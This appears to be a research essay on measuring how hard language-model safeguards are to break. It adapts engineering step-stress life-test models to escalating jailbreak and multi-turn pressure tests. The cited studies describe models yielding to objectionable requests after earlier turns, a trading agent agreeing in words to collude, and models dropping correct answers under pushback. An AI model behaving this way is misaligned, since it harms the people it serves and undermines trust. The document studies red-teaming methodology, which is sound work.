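| Attacker skill | People, by experience or record | No, though it probably does on average | The distance between ranks |
| Graded persuasion | Messages, by judged pressure | No | How a given model reacts to pressure |

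The number of attempts is the easiest measure to count and reproduce, but it ranks ten thousand copies of a weak prompt above ten excellent prompts. Computing power has a similar weakness, because an efficient attack may need far fewer queries than a clumsy one to find the same jailbreak. It also doesn't account for the thinking a person puts into an attack.

The number of conversation turns is an ambiguous measure of attack strength, which testers can overlook. If a break at any turn counts, a 20-turn conversation is at least as strong an attack as its first five turns, because it includes them. If testers grade only the final answer, a longer conversation may well be a weaker attack, for example because the earlier turns have made the model more likely to refuse. Pan and colleagues cite one statistical study of long adversarial conversations in which abrupt changes of meaning sharply raised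 the hazard of an inconsistent answer. This suggests that the content of a turn matters as well as its number.

Money is an attractive scale because computing power, wages and subscriptions can all be priced and added together. Buyers and regulators also understand it, and real attackers have budgets. But a threshold in dollars depends on prices as well as on the safeguard, so if the cost of running an attack halves, the threshold falls even though the model hasn't changed. FAR.AI's hundredfold spread in the cost of breaking leading models would still be meaningful after considerable price changes, but a difference of 30% probably wouldn't be.

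Expert hours also have a clear meaning outside the laboratory, but the number needed to break a system depends heavily on where the expert starts. In the UK AI Security Institute's two tests, only the faster break reused a public weakness. Testers could reduce this problem by fixing what the expert may know and use at the start, though the result would then apply only to attackers with that knowledge.

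When attacks are ordered by the attacker's skill, each stress level is represented by a person. An expert can in principle do everything a novice can, so success should rise with skill, but individuals vary, and a novice who copies a published jailbreak may beat a specialist. A laboratory would need several people at each rank to separate the effect of rank from differences between individuals. Ranks also have no units. The step from novice to graduate student may not be as large as the step from graduate student to professional, so a threshold "between ranks two and three" can't be used in a formula the way 200 V/mm can.

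Graded persuasion is the closest equivalent to raising a voltage, because testers can write messages in advance and have people rank them from mild to forceful. But the ranking reflects how forceful the messages seem to people, not how they affect a model. A model trained to recognise manipulation might refuse a forceful message more reliably than a mild one, while another model might do the reverse. Broadwater's tests of sampling temperature showed that increasing a perfectly ordered setting does not necessarily increase failures. A real attacker also has no reason to start with mild messages and would use whichever message works best.

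### Effort and intensity

The first five scales in the table measure effort. As effort increases, the chance that at least one attempt has broken the model can't go down, because later failed attempts don't undo an earlier break.

The cumulative chance of a break rises with each added attack, even when the attacks get weaker. Suppose five successive prompts have chances of 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of causing a break. The chance of at least one break after each is 5%, 8.8%, 11.5%, 13.3% and 14.2%. A rising curve on an effort scale is therefore no evidence that the attacks are in order of strength. To check the order, testers have to look at the hazard, which is the chance of a break at each step given that none has come yet. In this example, the hazard falls from 5% to 1%.

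An intensity scale orders the attacks themselves, but prompts ranked as "stronger" can work less well, most clearly with persuasion. Skill is also closer to intensity than to effort, because a more skilled attacker makes better attempts in the same time. Expert hours lie somewhere between intensity and effort, since experts can use the time to make more attempts or better ones.

Research on image classifiers measures an attack's effort separately from its intensity. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots one curve against ε and another against the number of iterations, the steps that an attack takes in its search. A defence that falls only after 100 iterations is more resistant to that attack than one that falls after ten, even if both end at zero accuracy. According to Carlini and colleagues' checklist, raising ε should raise the success rate, but doubling the iterations should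 not, because the search should already have converged. Testers can then attribute changes in the success rate to ε alone.

That procedure works because an ordinary classifier gives the same answer to the same picture every time. A language model that samples its answers can answer the same prompt differently each time, so more attempts keep producing more breaks. Testers of language models therefore have to make the same number of attempts at every level of intensity and report that number with the result.

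Test designers could also define level k as permission to use any attack from levels 1 to k, just as a larger perturbation budget ε permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. An ideal attacker would then never do worse at a higher level, but real testers might if having more options led them to spend their attempts on less effective attacks. The levels would also measure how many attacks the attacker can choose from, which is reasonable to measure, instead of the strength of a single message.

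### Checking the order before fitting a curve

Testers can fit a logistic curve, at least roughly, to almost any set of points, even when the attack levels are in the wrong order, so they should first check the order in an experiment separate from the escalating test. In this experiment, they apply each level to fresh conversations, in random order and with the same number of attempts per level, so that neither the effects of earlier attacks nor extra attempts can explain a higher success rate at one level than another.

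Suppose 200 attempts at each of five levels give 2, 6, 15, 9 and 30 breaks. The rates are 1%, 3%, 7.5%, 4.5% and 15%, so level four looks weaker than level three. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, however, and a drop of three points could easily be chance. With 2,000 attempts per level and the same rates, the standard error would be about 0.75 points, and the drop would be four times as large. Level four would then almost certainly be the weaker attack. (These figures treat attempts as independent, so the true errors may be larger.)

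A standard trend test would miss the drop between levels three and four because it checks only whether the rate rises overall. The rise from 1% to 15% would pass easily in both versions of the example, so testers also have to compare neighbouring levels. Isotonic regression can't check for the drop either, because it fits the closest curve that never falls. It would average levels three and four to 6% whether the drop was real or not.

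An average success rate can also hide cases where a higher attack level is weaker. If level four succeeds more often than level three on chemistry requests but less often on cybersecurity requests, the overall rate may still rise. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks example by example for a related reason. For language models, attacks should be compared on individual requests, or at least by topic, and across different models.

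If two levels turn out to be in the wrong order, testers can merge or swap them. A swap fits the scale to the model whose results prompted it, so testers then need to check the new order on models that weren't used to build the scale. Scionis and colleagues ran a similar check on their combination of attacks. They chose it using 17 classifiers and tested it on 13 others, where it came within 0.4 percentage points of its original performance. That is encouraging, but all 30 were hardened image classifiers, tested under precise limits on how much an attack could change an image. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest against every model, and a scale made of messages may transfer less well between models trained to refuse in different ways.

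The check is weakest at the bottom of the scale, where breaks are rare. Testers need about 430 attempts at each of two attack levels to have an 80% chance of telling a 5% break rate from a 10% one at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 0.1% from 0.2%, they need about 23,500 at each. Escobar and Meeker report the same difficulty with physical products, where test data usually reveal only the most serious faults in a model and typically provide little information near the conditions of normal use.

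## How step-stress models carry damage from one step to the next

The ordering check above avoids carry-over by using fresh conversations at every attack level. Engineers can't avoid it in a step-stress test, so they need a rule for how damage carries from one step to the next. There are several such rules, and the choice between them can change the result a lot.

### The cumulative exposure model

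Step-stress models usually carry damage from one step to the next with the cumulative exposure model, which N. M. Sedyakin proposed in 1966 and Wayne Nelson in 1980. *Properties of the Weibull cumulative exposure model* (Komori, 2012) sets out Nelson's two assumptions. The first is that a unit's remaining life depends only on the fraction failed so far, the share of such units that would have failed by this point in the test. The second is that if the stress now stays constant, the survivors fail according to the distribution for that stress, starting from that fraction.

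Let F₁(t) be the share of units that fail by time t under constant stress 1, and F₂(t) the share under constant stress 2. The engineers raise the stress at time τ, when a share F₁(τ) has failed. They then find the time s at which stress 2, applied from the start, would have produced the same share:

F₂(s) = F₁(τ)

From then on, the engineers treat the survivors as if they had spent s hours at stress 2 and no time at stress 1. The share of units that have failed by a later time t is F₂(s + t − τ). If the test has more steps, the engineers repeat the calculation at each one.

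Suppose lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution, F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/θ)^k). The scale θ is the time by which about 63% of units have failed. The hazard falls with age if the shape k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. In this example, the shape is 2 at both stresses, the scale is 100 hours at stress 1 and 10 hours at stress 2, and the test switches from stress 1 to stress 2 at 20 hours.

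By the switch, 1 − e^(−0.04) of the units have failed, or about 4%. Units run only at stress 2 would reach the same share after two hours, so s = 2. Five hours after the switch, the survivors have had the equivalent of seven hours at stress 2, and 1 − e^(−0.49) of all the units have failed, or about 39%.

*Robust Rao-type tests for step-stress accelerated life-tests under interval-monitoring* (2024) presents the same step as a shift of the clock, which in this example goes back 18 hours, from 20 to 2, so twenty hours at stress 1 count as two hours at stress 2. The example also assumes that stress changes the scale of the lifetimes but not their shape, a common simplification that *Robust inference for intermittently-monitored step-stress tests under Weibull lifetime distributions* (2022) calls the homogeneity condition.

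### Miner's rule

When all steps have the same shape parameter, the calculation reduces to adding up each step's time divided by its scale. Twenty hours at a scale of 100 contribute 0.2, and five hours at a scale of 10 contribute 0.5. The total is 0.7, which gives 1 − e^(−0.7²), the same 39% as before.

The idea of adding up fractions of life comes from Miner's rule, which dates from 1945 and describes fatigue. Under the rule, a part fails when the fractions of its life used up at each load add up to one. If a part would last 10,000 cycles under a light load and 1,000 under a heavy one, then 5,000 light cycles use up half its life and leave enough for 500 heavy ones.

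Miner's rule gives every unit the same life, whereas the cumulative exposure model allows lives to vary. In the Weibull example, a unit that would last 70 hours at stress 1 would last 7 hours at stress 2. The first 20 hours at stress 1 use up two-sevenths of its life, and the remaining five-sevenths lasts 5 hours at stress 2, so it fails at hour 25. Every unit with a shorter life has failed by then, so the fraction that has failed by hour 25 is F₁(70), which is again 39%.

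Komori asked whether the model describes wear and found that adding fractions isn't enough, because the answer depends on the shape parameter. If the shape is above 1, units that were in normal use for longer before the test are more likely to fail in it, as wear should make them. If the shape is exactly 1, earlier use makes no difference. If it is below 1, longer earlier use makes the units more durable, which Komori calls irrational.

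Komori's version of the model also has a stress threshold. Time spent at or below it uses up no life, so a test could begin with several mild steps without affecting the later ones.

### Two rival models

DeGroot and Goel (1979), in *Bayesian estimation and optimal designs in partially accelerated life testing*, proposed what statisticians now call the tampered random variable model. When the stress changes, the model multiplies a unit's remaining life by a fixed factor. If the factor is one-tenth, a unit with 50 hours left at stress 1 has five hours left at stress 2. In the example, this gives the same 39% as the cumulative exposure model. The two models give the same results whenever a change in stress multiplies all lifetimes by the same factor.

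The tampered failure rate model multiplies the hazard instead of the remaining life. Bhattacharyya and Soejoeti proposed it in 1989 for tests with two steps, and *Multiple step-stress accelerated life test: the tampered failure rate model* (Madi, 1993) extended it to any number of steps. In the example, the hazard at constant stress 2 is 100 times that at constant stress 1 at every age, so the model multiplies the hazard by 100 from hour 20 onwards. By hour 25, about 90% of the units have failed.

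The gap between 39% and 90% arises because the two models assign different ages to the survivors. Just before the switch, the hazard is 0.004 per hour. Cumulative exposure raises it to 0.04, the hazard of a unit that has spent two hours at stress 2. The tampered failure rate model raises it to 0.4, the hazard of a unit that has spent 20 hours at stress 2, although fewer than 2% of units would survive that long there. For Weibull lifetimes, the hazard is multiplied by the ratio of the old scale to the new one under cumulative exposure, and by that ratio raised to the power of the shape parameter under the tampered failure rate model.

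The tampered failure rate model, when its factor comes from constant-stress tests as it does here, is an example of what Bagdonavičius and Levulienė (2001) call absence of memory in *On goodness-of-fit for the absence of memory model*. The hazard at any moment depends on the present stress and the time since the test began, but not on earlier stresses, so 20 hours of mild use count the same as 20 hours of harsh use. Bagdonavičius and Levulienė consider this unnatural for units that age. For ordinary wear, cumulative exposure seems the more sensible default, but Balakrishnan and colleagues say the right choice depends on the product and on how it fails.

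Engineers who have only step-stress data may not notice that they have chosen the wrong model. Without constant-stress tests, they have to estimate the factor from the step-stress data, and with a factor of 20 instead of 100, the tampered failure rate model predicts the same 39% at hour 25 as cumulative exposure. Halfway through the second stage, cumulative exposure predicts that 18% of units have failed, and the tampered failure rate model predicts 22%. Engineers would need to test nearly 800 units to have an 80% chance of telling the models apart by the number of failures at that point. But for units that spend their whole lives at stress 2, cumulative exposure predicts a median life of 8.3 hours, while the tampered failure rate model with a factor of 20 predicts 18.6.

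### When all the models agree

If the hazard is constant at each stress, lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which is the Weibull with shape 1. With the same scales as before, the hazard is 0.01 per hour before the switch and 0.1 after it. The cumulative exposure model adds 0.2 for the first 20 hours and 0.5 for the next 5, which gives a failure probability of 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%, by hour 25. The tampered failure rate model, which multiplies the hazard by ten at the switch, and the tampered random variable model both give the same result.

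Jaenada, Millán and Pardo (2025) use this equivalence in *Robust Estimation in Step-Stress Experiments under Exponential Lifetime Distributions*, where they develop their theory for cumulative exposure and note that the results also hold for the other two models. But the equivalence also means that no one can determine from exponential data which model is right. Even a model in which the switch makes every survivor as good as new would predict 50%, because a constant hazard doesn't depend on age. The discrete version of this case is a series of independent attacks that each succeed with the same probability.

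Outside the exponential case, the models agree only under particular conditions. *Conditions for the coincidence of the TFR, TRV and CE models* (Wang and Fei, 2004) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for the two tampered models to match. *Tampered random variable modeling for multiple step-stress life test* (Sultana and Dewanji, 2021) extends the tampered random variable model to several steps and proves further results on when it matches the other two. It also covers discrete lifetimes, which would suit a test that counts attempts instead of hours.

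### A pure strength model and the order of steps

These models all describe how long a unit lasts under a load. In a pure strength model, each unit has a fixed strength and breaks as soon as the load exceeds it. A unit that survives the first minute at a given load will therefore survive a year at that load, and the lower steps of a test do not weaken the units that survive them.

Many real systems are somewhere in between. Bhuyan, Mitra and Dewanji (2016), in *Identifiability issues in dynamic stress–strength modeling*, describe some in which strength declines while stress accumulates, and others in which random shocks do damage only at the instant they arrive. They look for the conditions under which lifetimes alone identify such a model, since different combinations of decline and shocks might otherwise produce the same failures.

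The models also differ on whether the order of the steps matters. Suppose the Weibull example is reversed, with five hours of stress 2 followed by 20 hours of stress 1. Under cumulative exposure, the fractions add to 0.7 in either order, so 39% of units have failed by hour 25. The tampered failure rate model predicts 90% if the mild stress comes first but 27% if the harsh stress does, because the harsh stress then multiplies the low hazard of new units. Under a pure strength model, only the highest load counts, so the final share is the same in both orders, but every failure happens during the first stage if the harsh load comes first.

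Reversing the steps is therefore a good way to check for the tampered failure rate model, but the final count can't be used to distinguish wear from pure strength. To tell them apart, engineers need to compare units that have been through the lower steps with fresh units.

### Survivors and fresh units

In the Weibull example, engineers could take units that survived 20 hours at stress 1 and test them at stress 2 for five hours, alongside a group of new units. The models predict the following shares of failures.

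| Model and shape | Fresh units | Survivors of stress 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative exposure, shape 2 | 22% | 36% |
| Cumulative exposure, shape 1 | 39% | 39% |
| Cumulative exposure, shape 0.5 | 51% | 32% |
| Tampered failure rate, shape 2 | 22% | 89% |

If wear is building up, the survivors fail more often than the fresh units. With about 160 units in each group, engineers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 22% and 36%.

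Under a pure strength model, units that survive the first load break less often at the second load than fresh units do. Suppose 10% of units are too weak for the first load and 40%, including those 10%, are too weak for the second. Of the fresh units, 40% break at the second load. Among the survivors, only 30 of every 90 break, or 33%, because the weakest units have already broken. If the engineers also count the units that broke at the first load, 40% of the stepped group has broken by the end, the same as in the fresh group.

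The row for shape 0.5 has the same pattern, which is a reason to be careful with Komori's conclusion. A shape below 1 would make no sense for identical units that can only wear out. But in a batch of mixed quality, the hazard can fall without any unit improving, because the weak units fail early and the strong ones remain. Harmful requests to a language model are also a mixed batch, since some are much easier to get through than others.

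Wear raises the failure rate among units that have been through the earlier steps, while the early loss of weak units lowers it, so similar failure rates in the two groups could mean that both effects are absent or that they cancel out. Testers of language models can avoid this problem better than engineers can, because they can put the same request through the full series of steps in one conversation and test it only at the highest step in another. Both groups then contain the same requests. Only experiments on language models can show whether the earlier steps weaken a model.

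### Testing for memory

Bagdonavičius and Levulienė turned the comparison with constant-stress units into a formal test. One group of units goes through the steps, while other groups each stay at one of the stresses. They estimate the stepped group's accumulated hazard directly, then estimate it again by joining the relevant stretches from the constant-stress groups. If earlier stresses have no lasting effect, the two estimates should differ only by chance.

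The simulations ran the test 5,000 times for each of several Weibull shape parameters, on data from Sedyakin's model, in which earlier stresses do matter. For shape parameters above 1, the three stresses had scale parameters of 15, 10 and 8, and the false-alarm rate was 10%.

| Weibull shape | Detection rate with 400 units | Detection rate with 800 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.8 | 29% | 48% |
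| 2.3 | 62% | 87% |
| 3.0 | 89% | 99% |

At a shape parameter of 1, the models are identical, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. At moderate shape values, the test misses the effect quite often, even with hundreds of units.

The order of the steps can also make the test miss an effect. When the harshest stress came second and the mildest came last, the standard version detected the effect in only 5% of runs at shape 3, less than its false-alarm rate, because it adds up differences over time and those of opposite sign cancel out. A version that uses the largest accumulated difference at any time detected the effect in 81% of the same kind of runs.

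### Checking the fit of step-stress data

Engineers often have no constant-stress groups and inspect the units only occasionally, so their data are just the numbers of failures between inspections. They usually check the model's predictions against these counts with Pearson's chi-squared statistic. This is the squared difference between the observed and predicted numbers of failures in each interval, divided by the predicted number and summed over all intervals.

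Martín (2026) points out in *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* that this check ignores the order of the intervals. If the assumed lifetime distribution is wrong, the errors tend to run in the same direction over several consecutive intervals, but Pearson's statistic gives no extra weight to such a run. In one published test of 100 units, four families of lifetime distribution passed the check with p-values between 0.67 and 0.80, so the data gave no basis for choosing among them.

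Martín proposes two statistics that use running totals, so small errors in the same direction add up across intervals instead of counting separately. Both are based on the squared difference, at each inspection, between the share of units that have failed so far and the share the fitted model predicts. Taguchi's cumulative chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by F(1 − F), where F is the predicted share, which gives more weight to the beginning and end of the distribution. The other statistic weights all inspections equally.

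Taguchi's statistic improves modestly on Pearson's. Martín simulated tests in which the hazard rose with age (a Weibull shape of 1.4) and checked how often each statistic rejected a model with constant hazards, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 200 devices, as many as in the capacitor test, Taguchi's statistic rejected the wrong model in 27.5% of tests and Pearson's in 17.8%, so even the better statistic missed the error almost three times out of four. With 100 devices, the rejection rates were 14.8% and 11.0%. Martín repeats Escobar and Meeker's warning that data from accelerated tests usually reveal only serious faults in a model.

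The two stresses in that simulation were close together, with hazards that differed by a factor of only 1.35, and some other designs give the tests more power. For a design with a bigger jump between stresses and 64 units, Martín's large-sample approximation gives Taguchi's statistic a 78% chance of detecting a shape parameter of 1.5, compared with 45% for Pearson's.

That design comes from a real experiment on 64 miniature light bulbs made for 2 volts. The experimenter ran them at 2.25 volts for 96 hours and then at 2.44 volts until hour 140, by which time 53 had failed. An earlier analysis had assumed constant hazards and extrapolated to 2 volts without checking the fit. Neither of Martín's statistics rejects that assumption at the 5% level, with p-values of 0.08 for Taguchi's and 0.15 for Pearson's. In the running totals, the mismatch appears at the start of the test. The model predicts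 5.6 failures in the first 12 hours and 5.1 in the next 12, but the actual counts were zero and eight.

A more specific test, used only to check whether the Weibull shape differs from 1, gives an estimate of about 1.4 with a p-value of 0.04, which would suggest ageing. But two separate tests of the same type of bulb at constant voltages found no sign of ageing, and in both the first bulb failed within four hours. Martín concludes that the step-stress data alone can't show whether the bulbs age or this sample just had an odd start.

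Despite the paper's title, these calculations don't test the cumulative exposure rule on its own, because the model under test has exponential lifetimes, for which all the carry-over models coincide. A good fit therefore supports constant hazards but doesn't show which rule is right. Martín acknowledges the equivalence and suggests combining step-stress and constant-stress tests of the same product, which would make the rule testable.

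### Outliers

A few odd results can also distort the estimates. Engineers usually fit step-stress models by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. A unit that fails far earlier than the model predicts can change those values a lot. Such a result may come from a faulty unit, a recording error or an unexpected kind of failure.

Recent work uses the minimum density power divergence estimator as a robust alternative to maximum likelihood. It gives less weight to results that are improbable under the model. A tuning parameter, usually between 0 and 1, controls how much less, and at 0 the method is ordinary maximum likelihood. The estimator loses little precision when the data are clean. In Martín's main example, the strongest setting keeps about 92% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood for one stress and 96% for the other.

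Earlier robust methods for step-stress tests used only the number of failures between inspections. The 2025 paper by Jaenada and colleagues uses exact failure times, which avoids discarding information when the units are monitored continuously. Its sequel, *Robust Tests for Step-Stress Models under Exponential Lifetimes* (Jaenada, Millán and Pardo, 2026), covers hypothesis tests, such as testing whether stress affects lifetime. In its simulations, the robust tests kept their false-alarm rates and power when the data contained outliers, while the tests based on maximum likelihood did not.

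However, a robust fit does not protect the check of the model from outliers. Martín simulated tests of 200 devices in which the model was correct, except that 5% of the devices failed in the first interval regardless of their true lifetimes. Taguchi's statistic rejected the correct model in 23.5% of tests after a maximum likelihood fit, and in 18% to 21% after robust fits. A robust estimator can give these early failures less weight, but they remain in the observed totals that the statistic compares with the model.

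The opposite error is harder to notice. When Martín moved 5% of the devices into the group that survived the whole test, no statistic rejected the model more often than usual, because the fitted model adjusted to the extra survivors. In an attack test, breaks that the grader misses would add false survivors in the same way, and the fit statistics would not reveal them.

Handling early outliers takes judgement as much as statistics, because at the lowest attack level a robust estimator reduces the influence of both a grader's false alarms and real weaknesses that take almost no effort to exploit.

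## Whether pressure accumulates in a language model

Earlier stress has lasting effects on a capacitor's material, so the hours it spent at 145 °C still matter during the 250 °C stage. The history of attacks on a language model can be stored in several places, most of them outside the model.

### Where the history is stored

The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, stay fixed while people use it. Every new session starts from the same weights, so a thousand failed attacks, each in its own session, leave the model as strong as before. If testers repeat one unchanged attack on one request in fresh sessions, the hazard is constant, and the engineers' carry-over models all give the same result.

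Each time a language model answers, it processes the whole conversation so far, including its own refusals, so earlier turns can make failure more or less likely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites evidence for both. Meincke and colleagues (2026) inserted an earlier act of compliance into conversations with GPT-5 mini, and the share of objectionable requests that it did not refuse rose from 32.7% to 65.8%. In a study of multilingual attacks, the success rate fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first answer was a refusal. Part of that drop probably occurred because requests that a model refuses at first are likely to be harder to get answered throughout the conversation. But other researchers lowered the success rate by inserting made-up refusals, so the refusals themselves also have an effect.

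Some chat services have a memory feature that saves notes from one conversation and adds them to later ones. The effect of these notes on later failures presumably depends on their content. A record of refused requests might make failure less likely, and a note that makes the user seem trustworthy might make it more likely.

Developers can also monitor accounts across sessions and restrict those that keep sending suspicious messages. This makes later failure less likely, at least for those accounts. It also complicates the statistics. A test that ends when the developer blocks the account isn't an ordinary censored observation, because the attack itself caused the test to end.

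Finally, attackers learn from earlier attempts, which makes later failure more likely even though the model hasn't changed. Testers can exclude this effect by writing all the messages in advance.

### The same request after different histories

Jordan's own experiment comes close to the comparison a step-stress test needs, because it keeps the final request the same and changes only what comes before it. Jordan tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 60 requests, each asking for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions. Each request either opened a new conversation or followed one earlier exchange, in which the model answered a harmless question, refused a more extreme version of the request, or refused an extreme request on another topic. Each model received each request ten times per condition, and an answer counted as compliance only if two automated graders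 agreed.

| Model | Fresh conversation | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates in fresh conversations, but first refusing the larger request raised the rate for Opus 5 by 36.5 percentage points and lowered it for Gemini by 23. A carry-over correction estimated from one of these models would therefore have the wrong sign for the other. Asking the harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by about 18 points overall. The cumulative exposure model has no term for a load that reduces accumulated damage, which is roughly the effect the harmless question had.

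These requests asked for opinions, and the larger request came before the smaller one, the opposite of an escalating test. Starting with a larger request that was refused did not significantly raise any model's compliance with requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan found that it lowered Opus 5's compliance with those requests by 13.3 points. The effect sizes probably won't carry over to jailbreaks, but testers can't assume that earlier turns are harmless or that they always weaken a model.

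*The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for a lasting effect inside three open-weight models. The researchers found a direction in the models' internal activity that runs from the usual assistant persona towards other characters. Activity at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Across 15,000 user messages, the meaning of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. The researchers conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the model's previous position.

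In another of their experiments, a model's position during the first turn did correlate with the rate of harmful answers in the second (r between 0.39 and 0.52). However, the researchers moved the models in the first turn with a system prompt, a standing instruction that normally applies to the whole conversation. The harmful answers in the second turn may therefore reflect an instruction still in force rather than an after-effect of the first turn.

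Whether carry-over appears can depend on the failure criterion. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), an AI agent played Deutsche Bank's trading desk while a counterpart at UBS pushed it to collude. The researchers showed the agent up to 45 of the desk's real past replies as if the agent had written them. This more than doubled how often the agent agreed in words. The researchers found no effect on its trades, but with only ten runs per condition, they could have missed a modest one.

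### Survival curves over many turns

Some researchers already analyse conversations the way engineers analyse lifetimes. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) presents a safety training method for models that handle images and text, and plots the share of conversations still safe after each of ten turns. A conversation fails the first time its safety score drops below 2 on a scale from −3 to 3. The plot uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which multiplies the shares of surviving conversations that get through each turn, so it can include censored conversations. Conversations with the trained models stayed safe for longer, while the survival curves for untrained models often fell below one half.

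If pressure accumulates, the hazard, which is the chance of failure at a given turn after surviving the earlier ones, would have to rise as the conversation goes on. A falling survival curve isn't enough to show this. Even if every turn had the same 7% chance of failure, regardless of what came before it, only 48% of conversations would survive ten turns.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) estimated the hazard over 20 steps in 84,540 runs with eight models. Its task copied the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each step the agent could take the smaller reward, which counted as failure. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku and peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both an early and a late peak.

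The load in this test never rose, so a late peak in the hazard could mean that pressure accumulated, or that the agent was reacting to the step number, which it could see. An early peak followed by a low hazard could arise because weaker agents failed first, since the odds of failing at a given step were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult.

### Time-to-Inconsistency

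The most detailed survival study of conversations under pressure is *Time-to-Inconsistency* by Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025). They analysed 36,951 turns from nine language models, using 700 questions from 39 academic subjects. Every conversation in the analysis began with a correct answer. The tester then challenged the answer up to eight times, for example by asking whether the model was sure, claiming expertise or suggesting a particular wrong answer. A conversation failed at the first wrong answer, and was censored if it reached the end of round eight without one.

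Failure in this study means abandoning a correct answer, not breaking a safeguard. The eight kinds of challenge also aren't ranked from weak to strong, so the study is closer to a life test under mixed load than to a step-stress test.

The researchers turned each of the tester's messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The shift between two consecutive messages is

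D(t) = 1 − cos(e₍t−1₎, e₍t₎)

where e₍t₎ is the embedding of message t. The shift is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Cumulative drift is the sum of all the shifts so far, D(2) + … + D(t). Both quantities describe what the tester wrote and leave out the model's answers.

Li and colleagues then related drift to failure in two main ways. The first was a Cox model, which gives the hazard at round t as h₀(t) × e^(βx), where h₀(t) is a baseline of any shape and x is a feature of the conversation, such as drift. The model assumes proportional hazards, so a given amount of drift multiplies the hazard by the same factor in every round. Tests found a violation of this assumption for abrupt shifts between messages (p = 0.03 in the simpler model) but no clear violation for cumulative drift (p = 0.16).

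The researchers therefore also fitted accelerated failure time models, which don't assume proportional hazards. In these models, each feature multiplies the time to failure by some factor. A factor of 1.4, for instance, raises a median of five rounds to seven.

On conversations held back for testing, the best accelerated failure time models ranked survival times slightly better than the Cox models and had about half the prediction error. Part of that reduction in error looks doubtful, because one version had an error of 0.000 at round eight. No model could plausibly have identified perfectly the 52 of 140 test conversations that survived the whole test, so the calculation may have left them out.

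Both kinds of statistical model linked abrupt shifts to early failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7 and the time factor about 0.15. Cumulative drift appeared to delay failure, with time factors between 1.4 and 2.6 depending on the model. If this protective effect is real and extends to safeguards, escalating slowly makes the model harder to break, and a step-stress test would overestimate its strength against a fresh attack.

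### How survival can make drift look protective

Cumulative drift can only grow as a conversation continues, so conversations that last longer collect more of it. Suppose each new message adds a shift of 0.5, and shifts have no effect on failure. A conversation that fails in round two has a total of 0.5, while one that fails in round eight has a total of 3.5. The longer conversation lasted four times as long and has three more units of drift, so a model that uses the final totals would report a time factor of about 1.6 per unit. (The study may have scaled drift differently, so it means little that 1.6 falls inside the reported range.)

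Whether this happened depends on how the researchers entered drift into the accelerated failure time models, which use one value of each feature per conversation. If that value is the total at the end, conversations that survive longer have more time to drift, so the relationship between drift and survival could run in either direction.

The Cox model is less vulnerable to the effect of conversation length because it updates drift every round and compares only conversations that have reached the same round, which all contain the same number of shifts. Cumulative drift was also protective in this model, so conversation length can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison has a selection problem. The latest shift has its own coefficient, so the coefficient for cumulative drift mostly reflects earlier shifts. Conversations that have survived large earlier shifts are a selected group because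 the questions on which the model was easily moved have already dropped out, which is another case of the early loss of weak units.

The simpler Cox model includes a term for hidden differences between conversations, which should absorb some of this effect. But each conversation fails at most once, so the data contain little direct information about those differences.

Li and colleagues argue that the protective effect is "not a statistical artifact" because it appears in both kinds of statistical model, and they suggest that language models adapt as the conversation shifts. The result therefore doesn't depend on the proportional hazards assumption, which cumulative drift hadn't clearly violated anyway. But both kinds of statistical model use the same surviving conversations, so their agreement can't rule out a bias that affects both.

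The paper's risk groups also seem to contradict the finding that cumulative drift is protective. The paper describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. The same two figures appear in a table that groups conversations by the risk the simpler Cox model predicted, so the description may be a labelling mistake. If the description is correct, both results could still be true, because conversations with more cumulative drift also tend to contain abrupt shifts. But a tester would then see conversations with more drift fail earlier, and would find the protective effect only after a statistical adjustment.

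The models can still be useful for prediction. A warning system based on one of them raised an alert before failure in 76% of the test conversations that failed, with a median lead of two turns. It also raised an alert in 19% of those that survived. A feature can predict failure well without causing it, just as a long conversation predicts a large total drift.

### Adversarial Moral Stress Testing

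*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an escalating test within a conversation, because its design raises the pressure from round to round. The test begins with an ordinary ethical question, such as how to resolve a workplace dispute fairly. A second language model rewrites the question to add two of five stress factors: time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflict of interest. Each later round adds another randomly chosen factor to the conversation. The study tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, all at temperature 0.

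Automated rules score each answer for toxic language, matches with 24 patterns of unsafe advice, and refusal phrases. The robustness score is max(0, 1 − M + R), where M combines unsafe advice (weighted 0.7) with toxic language (0.3), and R measures refusal. A refusal therefore raises the score even when the user asks a reasonable question about a dispute at work. If earlier rounds made a model refuse more often, the model would seem to be getting more robust.

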